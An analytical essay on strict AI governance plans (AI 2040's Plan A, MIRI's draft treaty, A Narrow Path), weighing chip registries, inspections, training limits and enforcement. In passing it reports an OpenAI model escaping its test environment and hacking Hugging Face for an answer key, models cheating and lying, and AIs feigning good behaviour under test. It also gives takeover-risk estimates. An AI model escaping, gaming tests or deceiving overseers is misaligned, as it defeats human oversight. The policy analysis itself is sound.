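# Reduced versions of strict AI governance plans: what can be kept when political support is limited

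## Strict AI governance plans and the support they have

A strict AI governance plan is a proposal for governments to limit or halt the development of the most capable AI through binding rules, with inspections to catch cheating and penalties to deter it. Research and campaign groups have published several such plans since 2024. No government has adopted one, and the rules governments have passed are far milder. Some people who favour strict plans have therefore begun to ask about reduced versions, which drop, weaken or postpone some provisions so that a government can adopt the rest with less political will. Political will is how much sacrifice and conflict a government will accept to adopt and enforce a measure.

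### Why some researchers want binding limits

AI companies produce a system in two stages. During training, thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. During inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks for users. Both stages use compute, the processing power of those chips. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Compute is the part of AI that is easiest for a government to find. An algorithm can be copied onto a memory stick, but the largest data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), are the size of small cities and use the output of whole power plants.

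The main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. Leading companies say they intend to build it. Many researchers worry about an earlier step, when AI systems become able to do AI research without human help. Each generation could then speed up work on the next, a runaway process that researchers call an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gave even odds that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

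Kokotajlo ranks five dangers. He worries least about misuse by terrorists and other weak actors, followed by mass unemployment, and then a war between great powers in which one side strikes because it sees that the balance of power is about to shift. He worries more about concentration of power, in which a president or chief executive who commands a huge population of superhuman AIs may no longer need anyone's consent. He worries most about loss of control, in which AIs pursue goals that their makers never intended and humans can no longer stop them.

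The argument for that last fear is that testing may not reveal the worst failures in time. Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and repairing it. But an AI that had picked up unintended goals, and understood its own situation, might behave well in tests and misbehave only once humans could no longer correct it. Kokotajlo points to an incident in 2026 in which an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack a separate company, Hugging Face, in search of the answer key to its test. This is good evidence that current models can escape a test environment and hack other systems, but weaker evidence for the hidden, long-range scheming the argument depends on, since the model was only trying to get a better score.

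Strict plans rely on binding rules because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and a country that slows its companies loses ground to other countries. Voluntary caution therefore lasts only while the company or country is ahead. Rules that bind all rivals remove this disadvantage. Rivals who distrust one another will also want to verify that the others are complying, which is why the strict plans include chip counts and foreign inspectors. People who think superintelligence is decades away, or that it will be easy to control, have much less reason to support these measures.

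### Three strict plans

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and released in July 2026, is the most detailed of the plans. It is a year-by-year story in which decisions in Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements, summarizes the plot. The United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both sides declare their chips, admit each other's inspectors and stop new training for a time. Research then resumes in public view until 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field and the governments call another pause. They use this pause to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. Each country regulates its own companies throughout, and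 there is no world regulator. Despite the pauses, the economy nearly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for more than two decades, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Here too the United States and China would lead a coalition, but its purpose would be to halt AI development. The agreement would cap the size of training runs with a FLOP threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations, and would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using today's AI applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risks that prompted it.

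ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, published the earliest of the three plans, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. The plan has three phases. In the first, countries pass national rules that prevent the creation of superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, international institutions keep those rules from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the third, scientists work towards powerful AI that humans can control. MIRI and ControlAI would halt first and decide later how to go on, while the AI Futures Project would keep AI advancing to the level of human experts and then halt for a long time.

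### A scale of political will

Plan A takes its letter from a scale that several writers on AI risk use. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ranked possible futures by their level of political will and gave each a lead time, meaning how long developers could delay for safety work before competition forced them to move on. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company has two to nine months, which is its lead over competitors. Under Plan D, there is no such lead time, and safety work depends on a small team inside a company with a limited share of its compute. Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, in which hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk.

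Other authors use the same letters differently, and B and C cause the most confusion. For Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, "burn the lead" is a name for Plan B: Washington builds an advantage of a year or more over China, partly by sabotage, and then spends it on alignment research. In *AI 2040* "burn the lead" is the name of Plan C, and Plan B is "Fight China". The letters stay stable if they stand for whoever does the restraining:

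- Plan A is a verified slowdown that the United States and China agree on.
- Plan B is a push by the US government to stay ahead of China and use the time gained.
- Plan C is a cautious leading company spending some of its own lead.
- Plan D is an open race, with a few worried employees.
- Plan S, which *AI 2040* adds, is an indefinite halt.

According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040*'s supplement on comparing plans also adds a Plan "C+" between B and C, in which the US government regulates its own companies but leaves China's alone.

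Plan S is hard to rank by the political support it needs. It requires a deal between the same two governments as Plan A, and they would have to give up most of the gains that Plan A offers as a reward. In that respect it needs more support than Plan A. But a ban is easier to explain and harder for an inexpert regulator to get wrong, and Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public to demand one. The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S might even be better than its own plan, Plan A. It prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown to break down within a decade or so, though Kokotajlo says he might switch if halts turned out to be more feasible and more stable than he now believes.

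Greenblatt first estimated the risk of AI takeover at 75% under Plan E, about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A. By the time *AI 2040* appeared, with Greenblatt among its six authors, he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% and kept Plan D at about 45%. By his newer estimates, the risk under Plan A is about three fifths lower than under Plan D, whereas his first estimates put it more than four fifths lower. He now expects a risk of 7% only under a nearly ideal Plan A.

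Eli Lifland, another of the authors, made the estimates for the supplement that compares the plans. The table lists his median estimates, as reported by Hamamoto, alongside Greenblatt's lead times and the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening. Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding a takeover, but the table shows the chance that one occurs.

| Plan | Who restrains development | Lead time (Greenblatt) | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Authors' odds that it happens |
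|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Governments, by a joint halt | no figure | no figure | no separate figure |
| A | The US and China together | 10 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US government, against China | 1–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Almost nobody | no figure | 75% | 25–50% |

These figures are judgements, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact values, but the disagreements between the authors are still informative. In Lifland's estimates, the largest single gain, 22 points, comes from moving from Plan B to Plan A, which needs a deal with China. Greenblatt puts the takeover risk under Plan C at about 20%, almost the same as his revised figure for Plan A, so nearly all of the reduction in risk from Plan D to Plan A would come from having a cautious company with a few months to spare. (The 20% comes from the scenario's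 chapter on Plan C and may not rest on quite the same assumptions.) Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, put the risk under Plan C at roughly 70%.

I would guess that most of this gap comes down to how long alignment takes.

A treaty adds little if a few months of careful work are enough, because a responsible company can then get most of the benefit without one. Kokotajlo insists that the work will take years, in which case only governments can provide enough time. Plan C also carries a danger besides AI takeover, since a company that kept control of its AIs would still hold extraordinary power. Lifland puts the chance of what he calls a great future at 20% under Plan C and 42% under Plan A.

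The authors doubt that Plan A will be adopted. 80,000 Hours gives their odds that it or something like it happens as 5 to 20%, slightly above the 3 to 15% in the supplement. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and the supplement's estimates of takeover under Plan A are higher, at 19 to 30%. Multiplying the interview's figures gives a 4 to 17% chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and then avoids total catastrophe. All five authors who gave odds rate Plan D the most likely course. Marsh likewise called political will in the US government "extremely low" and thought C or D most probable. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into making Plans C and D turn out better, because people will probably have to work in those worlds.

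### Support in 2025 and 2026

At first sight, American opinion looks more favourable than those odds suggest. The share of people who told the pollster YouGov that AI would harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. That month YouGov also found that 43% were concerned that AI could drive humanity to extinction.

But someone can tell a pollster that AI will harm society without being willing to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or slower access to new models, or to change their vote over the issue. Pew's February 2025 ranking of 24 national problems did not include AI, and only about 1% of respondents named it when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem. The polls show that a politician who proposed limits would find a sympathetic audience, but not how long that sympathy would survive a campaign about the limits' drawbacks.

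By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress (some 7%) had spoken publicly about human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but their statements do not commit them to vote for a remedy. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for evaluation before release, backed by penalties. Hawley did so while his own party's administration was pushing against such regulation. A statute has an advantage over action a president takes alone because it outlasts the president. Marsh similarly argues that Congress has more continuity than an executive whose priorities can change every four years.

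Strict plans also need the support of the executive branch, which negotiates with other countries and enforces the laws Congress passes. In July 2026, Axios' *First look*, a news report on the release of *AI 2040*, described the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. The administration's executive order on AI almost did not pass, and it does not cover biological risks or loss of control, the main danger strict plans are meant to prevent.

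Agreement between rival states is the rarest kind of support, and an American president who wants a deal and has the votes for it could still fail to get one. The short scenarios for Plans B, C and D in *AI 2040* all include negotiations with China, and the talks fail each time because the United States will not let China verify American compliance.

A plan can have one of these kinds of support and lack the rest. Plan S may well have the most natural support among voters and the least among officials. Plan B needs a determined president and money from Congress, but not Beijing's consent. Plan C can go ahead without any public decision if the leading company is willing. Plan A needs the US and Chinese governments to agree and to keep enforcing the agreement for a decade or more, which in the United States means through several elections. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a major deal with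 China, a real slowdown of the companies and full openness of research all look unlikely, with openness probably the least likely.

His team published anyway. They think it is still good to recommend the right thing, as Axios reported, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Kokotajlo also doubts that anyone can say what will be possible in a few years. In his experience, people in Washington are good at judging what could pass today but bad at judging what could pass after AI has changed the country. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred tabletop exercises in which participants play presidents, companies and AIs. Many of the players in charge of countries let the race continue and then reversed completely, often after a single incident such as an AI escaping from its data centre. In most of those games the reversal came too late to help. The exercises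 reflect what the players find plausible, so they are weak evidence about real governments.

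## How the parts of a strict plan depend on each other

Before a government drops part of a strict plan, it needs to know which other parts would stop working. Plan A and the MIRI agreement are detailed enough to analyze provision by provision. They differ on whether AI research should continue, but both control it mainly through chips, and their early steps come in much the same order.

The blogger hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that during Plan A's first pause, equipment would probably let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models below the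 ceiling. Other countries accept the rules in exchange for access to the AIs, data centres on their soil and a share of the wealth.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of the MIRI agreement, a treaty with fifteen articles, and a commentary. Scher and colleagues describe many of the treaty's numbers as best guesses. The United States and China form an Executive Council, and each can veto its decisions. A technical body under the Council registers chips, coordinates inspections and classifies research as permitted, controlled or banned.

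### Finding the chips

Inspectors can only visit data centres that someone has found, so both plans begin with a chip registry. Scher and colleagues reject registering only new chips, even though this would be easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small a share of the world's stock they become. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was leaving some chips unregistered.

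Most chips are easy to find. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents has a large footprint, electrical substations and a heat signature that satellites can detect. Sales records show where many of the rest are. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. New chips are even easier to find, because only a few factories can make them and both governments would post inspectors there.

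Under the MIRI agreement, owners must declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025). Scher and colleagues expect authorities to begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest in the second year. Article V of their own draft allows only 120 days for all clusters, so the smallest would miss the deadline. They also think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and official sales records are least useful for those chips.

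### What the missing chips could do

No registry will be complete, so a lot depends on how fast a government could move with the chips it had hidden. A list of research suggestions that followed the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* by a day gives a starting point. Its best guess is that ten times less compute for research would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Suppose the relationship is a power law, so that every further tenfold cut slows the explosion by the same factor. Then:

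slowdown = (compute reduction)^0.78

The exponent is 0.78 because 10^0.78 is about 6. If a government hid 1.5% of the chips and gave them all to a secret project, the project would have about 67 times less compute than the full stock (1 ÷ 0.015), and its intelligence explosion would run about 26 times slower. If inspectors found only 90% of the chips, the project would have ten times less compute and its intelligence explosion would run about 6 times slower.

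The last column below assumes an explosion that would take five months with every chip available. That figure is back-calculated to roughly match Astral Codex Ten's report that a project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade.

| Share of chips located | Secret project's compute | Slowdown (from the 80% interval) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 67 times less | 26 times (10–44) | 11 years |
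| 95% | 20 times less | 10 times (5–15) | 4 years |
| 90% | 10 times less | 6 times (3.5–8) | 2.5 years |
| 80% | 5 times less | 3.5 times (2.4–4.3) | 1.5 years |

These figures extrapolate from one uncertain estimate, which describes a tenfold cut, and the first row goes well beyond that. For the hidden 1.5%, the interval runs from 4 to 18 years. The comparison with the full stock also gives a high estimate of the slowdown. If only half of the world's chips would otherwise have done research, the disadvantage falls from 67 to 33 times and the slowdown from 26 to about 15 times. On the other hand, the secret project in *AI 2040*'s cheating branch is smaller, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, or 0.25%. The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about secret projects. Most of its doubt about the sixfold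 figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

A registry that missed a tenth of the chips could be adequate for a two-year pause but not for a ten-year one. A government that trims a plan by accepting an incomplete registry is therefore also accepting a short pause, even if the treaty sets a longer one.

### Checking what the chips do

Both plans bring chips into sites that the other side can inspect, which Plan A calls "whitesites", because a chip's location alone does not show whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Under the MIRI agreement, large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters send their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Concentrating the chips keeps the number of sites small enough for inspectors to cover and makes the chips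 easier to disable if their owner breaks the deal.

Moving the chips to a few places may be only a temporary measure, because inspectors would not need them there if the chips could securely report their own use. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two, provided the registry already covered those chips.

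Inspectors could check how chips are used in several ways. The crudest relies on slow cables between chips. Training, at least with 2025 algorithms, requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables can run models but cannot train large ones. A finer method uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing between chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the system commits to a record of the traffic in advance, and inspectors later check random samples in an environment with no outside connection. From these, they can tell whether the chips were training or running a model, and whether the model was on the approved list.

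This equipment still needs development. Astral Codex Ten puts the preparation time at one to two years, while *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, puts it at a few years of serious effort, including building special-purpose hardware. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists questions that engineers still have to answer, such as whether an optical signal needs amplifying after a tap splits it, and whether factories could make enough taps in time. Cankaya would start by demonstrating an inference-only retrofit, which is also what Plan A needs first. A president who hoped to sign a deal like Plan A's in 2029 would have to fund this work by about 2027, probably long before there was enough support for the deal.

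Until the equipment works, the MIRI agreement requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. This keeps the limits enforceable, but it shuts down services that people already rely on, which is hardest for a government with little political will.

### Limits on training

Once inspectors can check use, a limit on training is more than a promise. The MIRI agreement counts the total operations in a training run:

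- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must open its code and data to review, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement bans training, though the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
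- For further training of a finished model, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP.

The main limit is low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-V3 again, a Chinese model close to the frontier in mid-2025 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The separate limit on further training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by then, and many of those models have public weights that no government can recall.

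These thresholds work only alongside the cap on unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in 12 days, and one of 100,000 in under three hours.

Plan A limits what an AI can do instead of how much computing is used to train it. Scher and colleagues would prefer that too, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Governments that want a capability ceiling therefore need to see the research that leads up to each model. They wouldn't need that access if they only limited the number of operations used in training.

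A rising ceiling also requires protection against theft. In *AI 2040*, training resumes in January 2030 because both sides have become confident that they can protect model weights from theft. The AI Futures Project accepts that the pause could last longer without that confidence. It is still looking for better ways to limit what a developer can gain by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

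### Research rules and openness

Better algorithms weaken a fixed FLOP threshold every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip cap would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half to keep the same protection. Some advances are sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

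The MIRI agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers, records of where former AI researchers now work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think these checks may be feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers, and satellites would not find them. The research ban is probably the hardest rule in the agreement to verify, but the chip rules would not stay effective for many years without it.

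Plan A relies on openness instead. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier training centres would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this openness the main mechanism for deciding what the regulations should be. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 with continual learning, in which AI learns on the job from relatively little data. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice and start arguing about it while the results are still preliminary. Without openness, governments would have to set the ceiling based on whatever companies chose to tell them. Filtered transparency, in which selected auditors see the research, might preserve part of the warning.

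Openness makes the registry more important, because a secret project can read the published algorithms too. Plan A would therefore get most of its progress from larger training runs, which a project with few chips cannot copy. The AI Futures Project is unsure how well that would work. If restricting large experiments did not slow software progress much, it thinks the plan might have to limit total compute instead.

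Public openness is central to Plan A, but the MIRI agreement can do without it because it restricts the research that Plan A would publish. The agreement's technical body passes all its information to the US and Chinese governments, but the details of its tests on new models stay secret by default, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Negotiators who removed the research ban from the MIRI agreement would have to replace it with openness or something like it.

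### Enforcement and the end of the deal

The MIRI agreement sets out steps for dealing with suspected cheating. A government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then call for an inspection of a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, take hardware away or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

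These surprise inspections have a serious weakness, because the Council can only approve one by consensus. Its two initial members would be China and the United States, so each could block inspections on its own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, as well as continuous monitoring at declared sites. But inspectors could enter an undeclared building, which that monitoring does not cover, only if the suspected country agreed.

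Enforcement also has to reach countries outside the deal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members therefore agree to withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from countries that stay out, which gives those countries a reason to join.

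Both plans also prepare for the deal's collapse, when computing power built up under the restrictions (the compute overhang) could allow a faster race. A country that leaves the MIRI agreement must give 12 months' notice and use that year to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Only the threat of sanctions or force would make a departing superpower comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A does include kill switches, which the rival would hold for computing power added after the deal. Engineers would have to install and test those switches while the two governments were still cooperating, because neither would let the other do it during a crisis.

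### Threats in place of an agreement

Plan A calls this last arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the other's new chips, so neither gains much by walking out. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power would strike first because the other could always strike back. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that it contains no procedure for settling disputes short of complete destruction.

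"Superintelligence Strategy", a proposal from March 2025, centres on threats. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert interference with training runs to military strikes on data centres. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and that MAIM therefore already describes the great powers' position.

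MAIM is attractive when support is low because it needs no treaty or foreign inspectors, and a president could order covert sabotage without asking voters to accept anything. But the threatening state still has to learn that a rival's project has become dangerous, and without inspectors it depends on spies. It also has to tell the rival in advance what it would attack, which amounts to announcing a limit on AI development. And it has to know where the data centres are. Rivals who expect an attack have good reason to hide their chips or spread them out, and better algorithms will make that easier. Striking a nuclear power's data centres would also take political will, possibly more than signing a treaty with it.

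American threats against Beijing would not slow an American company. Only a credible Chinese threat could do that, and both governments might respond to such threats by racing to just below the point where they expected an attack. Destroying a data centre would also leave intact any copies of the weights held elsewhere and the algorithms that researchers have already published.

Threats may deter an open rush to build superintelligence in a few very large data centres, and any agreement will need some threat behind it. But threats are a poor replacement for a registry and inspections, because they work best against sites whose location and purpose both sides already know.

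### A table of dependencies

The last column of the table lists what a government could use instead, usually at a higher cost or with less protection.

| Provision | What it needs first | What fails without it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Reporting laws, sales records, intelligence work | Nobody can rule out a large secret project | None for existing chips |
| Control of new chips | Inspectors in a few factories | The registry goes out of date | A ban on making AI chips |
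| Inspected sites | The registry | Inspectors have too many places to cover | Secure reporting by the chips, once it exists |
| Checks on chip use | The registry, access to sites, tested equipment | Training limits become promises | Switching the chips off |
| Training limits | Checks on use; for a capability ceiling, also openness and secure weights | Development continues under inspection | A cap on total compute |
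| Research ban (MIRI) | Domestic laws, a list of banned topics, protection for whistleblowers | Thresholds lose force, by about threefold a year | Thresholds that fall every year, for a short time |
| Openness (Plan A) | Rules on what to publish, secure weights | Governments cannot see which capabilities are coming | Filtered transparency, in part |
| Enforcement | Evidence from the registry and inspections | Cheating costs nothing | Threats by single states, in part |
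| Exit rules | The registry; for Plan A, working kill switches | The race restarts with more compute | Limits on chip production |

### A provisional test of what is essential

The table suggests that a provision is essential if governments cannot check or enforce the other provisions without it, or if they cannot add it later.

The chip registry is essential on both counts, since chips spread to more owners and countries each year governments wait. Checks on chip use are essential on the first count, and kill switches on the second. Moving chips to central sites is essential now but may not be once chips can report on themselves. The exact FLOP numbers are not essential on either count. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body can change them immediately in an emergency, and the change lasts thirty days unless the Council extends it.

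Scher and colleagues also sketch how to build up to their agreement in stages, and the order largely fits this test. In the first stage, governments track chips and pay for research on verification. In the second, the United States and China confidentially disclose their most important AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. They negotiate limits only in the third stage. The sketch is a hypothetical example, not a recommendation.

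The test identifies which measures a government should not postpone, but not which ones make people safer. With a registry, inspectors and kill switches, two governments could monitor each other's AI development in detail, but without a limit on training they could still race. Scher and colleagues doubt that limits on training can wait. They argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to police its use as well as the training of new models, which requires much more invasive checks. If they are right, some limit on training is also essential, because after a certain point adding one no longer works. They add that the field cannot reliably predict when AI systems will reach that point.

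## The case that only a full halt is enough

Scher and colleagues think a limit on training has to come early and has to be a halt. They say their plan would fail without its most burdensome parts, including the research ban, a halt that could last decades and the search for existing chips. If they are right, most reduced versions would only postpone the catastrophe.

### Whether extra time makes superintelligence safe

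In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Nobody can tell why an AI made a choice by reading its hundreds of billions of weights, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues add that companies have failed at problems easier than alignment. In late 2025, users could still trick the best models into producing forbidden output, and the models still cheated on tasks and lied to users.

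Supporters of Plan A reply that AIs below the dangerous level could do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because the first human-level AIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to align these AIs first, or get honest work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues allow that this might succeed if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. They also accept that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially compared with the current race, but they object that nobody could know in advance whether five years was enough. Their position is less absolute than the book's claim, and it allows that a reduced plan has some value.

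In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably to back away from superintelligence altogether, but that most people would push on instead. An especially competent and lucky world might still heed the warning signs and switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance.

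For someone who agrees with Soares, the most valuable parts of Plan A are those that produce evidence of danger and those that let governments halt AI development, while the exact level of the capability ceiling matters much less. A reduced version that kept the ceiling but hid the research would be a poor choice, because fewer people would see the warning signs.

Much of the dispute is about how much extra time improves the odds of avoiding a takeover. Lifland assumes that it improves them a great deal in estimating that the risk of takeover falls from 75% in an open race to 28% under Plan A. If present methods cannot work at any speed, ten more years would help only by giving people a chance to change their approach.

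### Whether a ban is simpler

Under Plan S, a regulator mainly has to check that nobody is training a new model above a fixed size, while Plan A requires regulators to decide repeatedly, for years and across dozens of companies, whether a more capable model is safe.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A imagined how an attempt to regulate algorithmic progress might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics notice that its model seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre's effect on fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference.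 The commenter doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather have governments control physical things such as chips and factories.

Lifland agrees that simplicity is the main advantage of Plan S, since a single misjudgement under Plan A could let a dangerous model through. But unless the halt is permanent, regulators will face the same judgements when training resumes. A halt is also simple only where it applies to training. MIRI's version includes a research ban, and officials would have to decide topic by topic what the ban covers.

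### Methods that run on small computers

Both plans control AI mainly through large data centres, so both could fail if someone learned to build superintelligence on a few ordinary machines. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this will probably happen if researchers can keep publishing freely. The commenter cites Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who believes that progress is limited more by the number of people experimenting with small models than by the supply of chips. Byrnes expects that once these people find the right method, tens of thousands of actors could use it.

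The commenter wants governments to treat advanced AI knowledge somewhat as they treat nuclear secrets. Researchers would need security clearances and would face criminal penalties for spreading what they knew. Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories, and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone pointed out in reply that both governments would then learn of any highly efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The commenter conceded that extinction would probably still follow within three years, and valued secrecy mainly because it would delay the discovery of such an algorithm. The AI Futures Project objects that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

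Scher and colleagues also worry about small computers, which is one reason for their research ban. They fear that an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, could succeed with far less compute, and they say their agreement would not hold up if that happened. Even without a new approach, steady progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. They are unsure whether governments could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

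Besides favouring larger training runs, Plan A relies on openness to slow the discovery of better algorithms, because a company gains less from a discovery it cannot keep secret. This effect looks weak, since many researchers want to publish and may work harder if they can. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who worked on Plan A, accepted this point on a podcast and said that most of the slowing has to come from regulation. A reduced version that kept openness but gave up the power to restrict experiments would therefore lose most of what slows algorithmic progress, while still spreading new algorithms to everyone.

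The strength of the objection depends on what share of algorithmic progress requires large computers. One participant in that discussion, defending Plan A, put it at about 90%. A reply to Mowshowitz's essay similarly assumes that sudden improvements that work with far less than frontier compute are rare. Byrnes and MIRI take the possibility of such a breakthrough more seriously.

As a rough calculation, suppose that algorithms would otherwise become three times more efficient each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, and that stopping large experiments removes only the share of progress, *s*, that depends on them. Efficiency then improves each year by a factor of 3^(1−*s*).

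| Share that needs large experiments | Yearly gain once they stop | Time until a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 times | 2 years |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 21 years |

If the 90% figure is right, a fixed limit on training could stay useful for decades even without a research ban. At 50%, it would be badly out of date within one presidential term. Averages also hide sudden advances. Another sevenfold gain like the transformer's would deliver about 18 years of the last row's slow progress at once.

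### How long a halt would last

MIRI would lift the halt only under demanding conditions. Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods work, and a globally monitored project to continue development. They think this could take decades. Some supporters of a halt would use the time to raise human intelligence, for instance through genetic engineering, so that wiser people could work on the problem. The AI Futures Project replied that raising the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations is almost impossible within 30 years.

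The usual objection is that no treaty would hold for that long. *AI 2040*, as quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after thirty years. But thirty years might be enough for much of what MIRI wants, so this is odd evidence against a halt. Lifland's own estimate is more pessimistic, with a 35–40% chance that a slowdown or pause agreement would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. If that risk stayed constant, the agreement would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years and a 5–8% chance of lasting thirty. The risk might well fall as governments came to trust the inspections. But Lifland tentatively guesses that a halt would be less stable than Plan A, because better AIs could help build technology that keeps an agreement in place.

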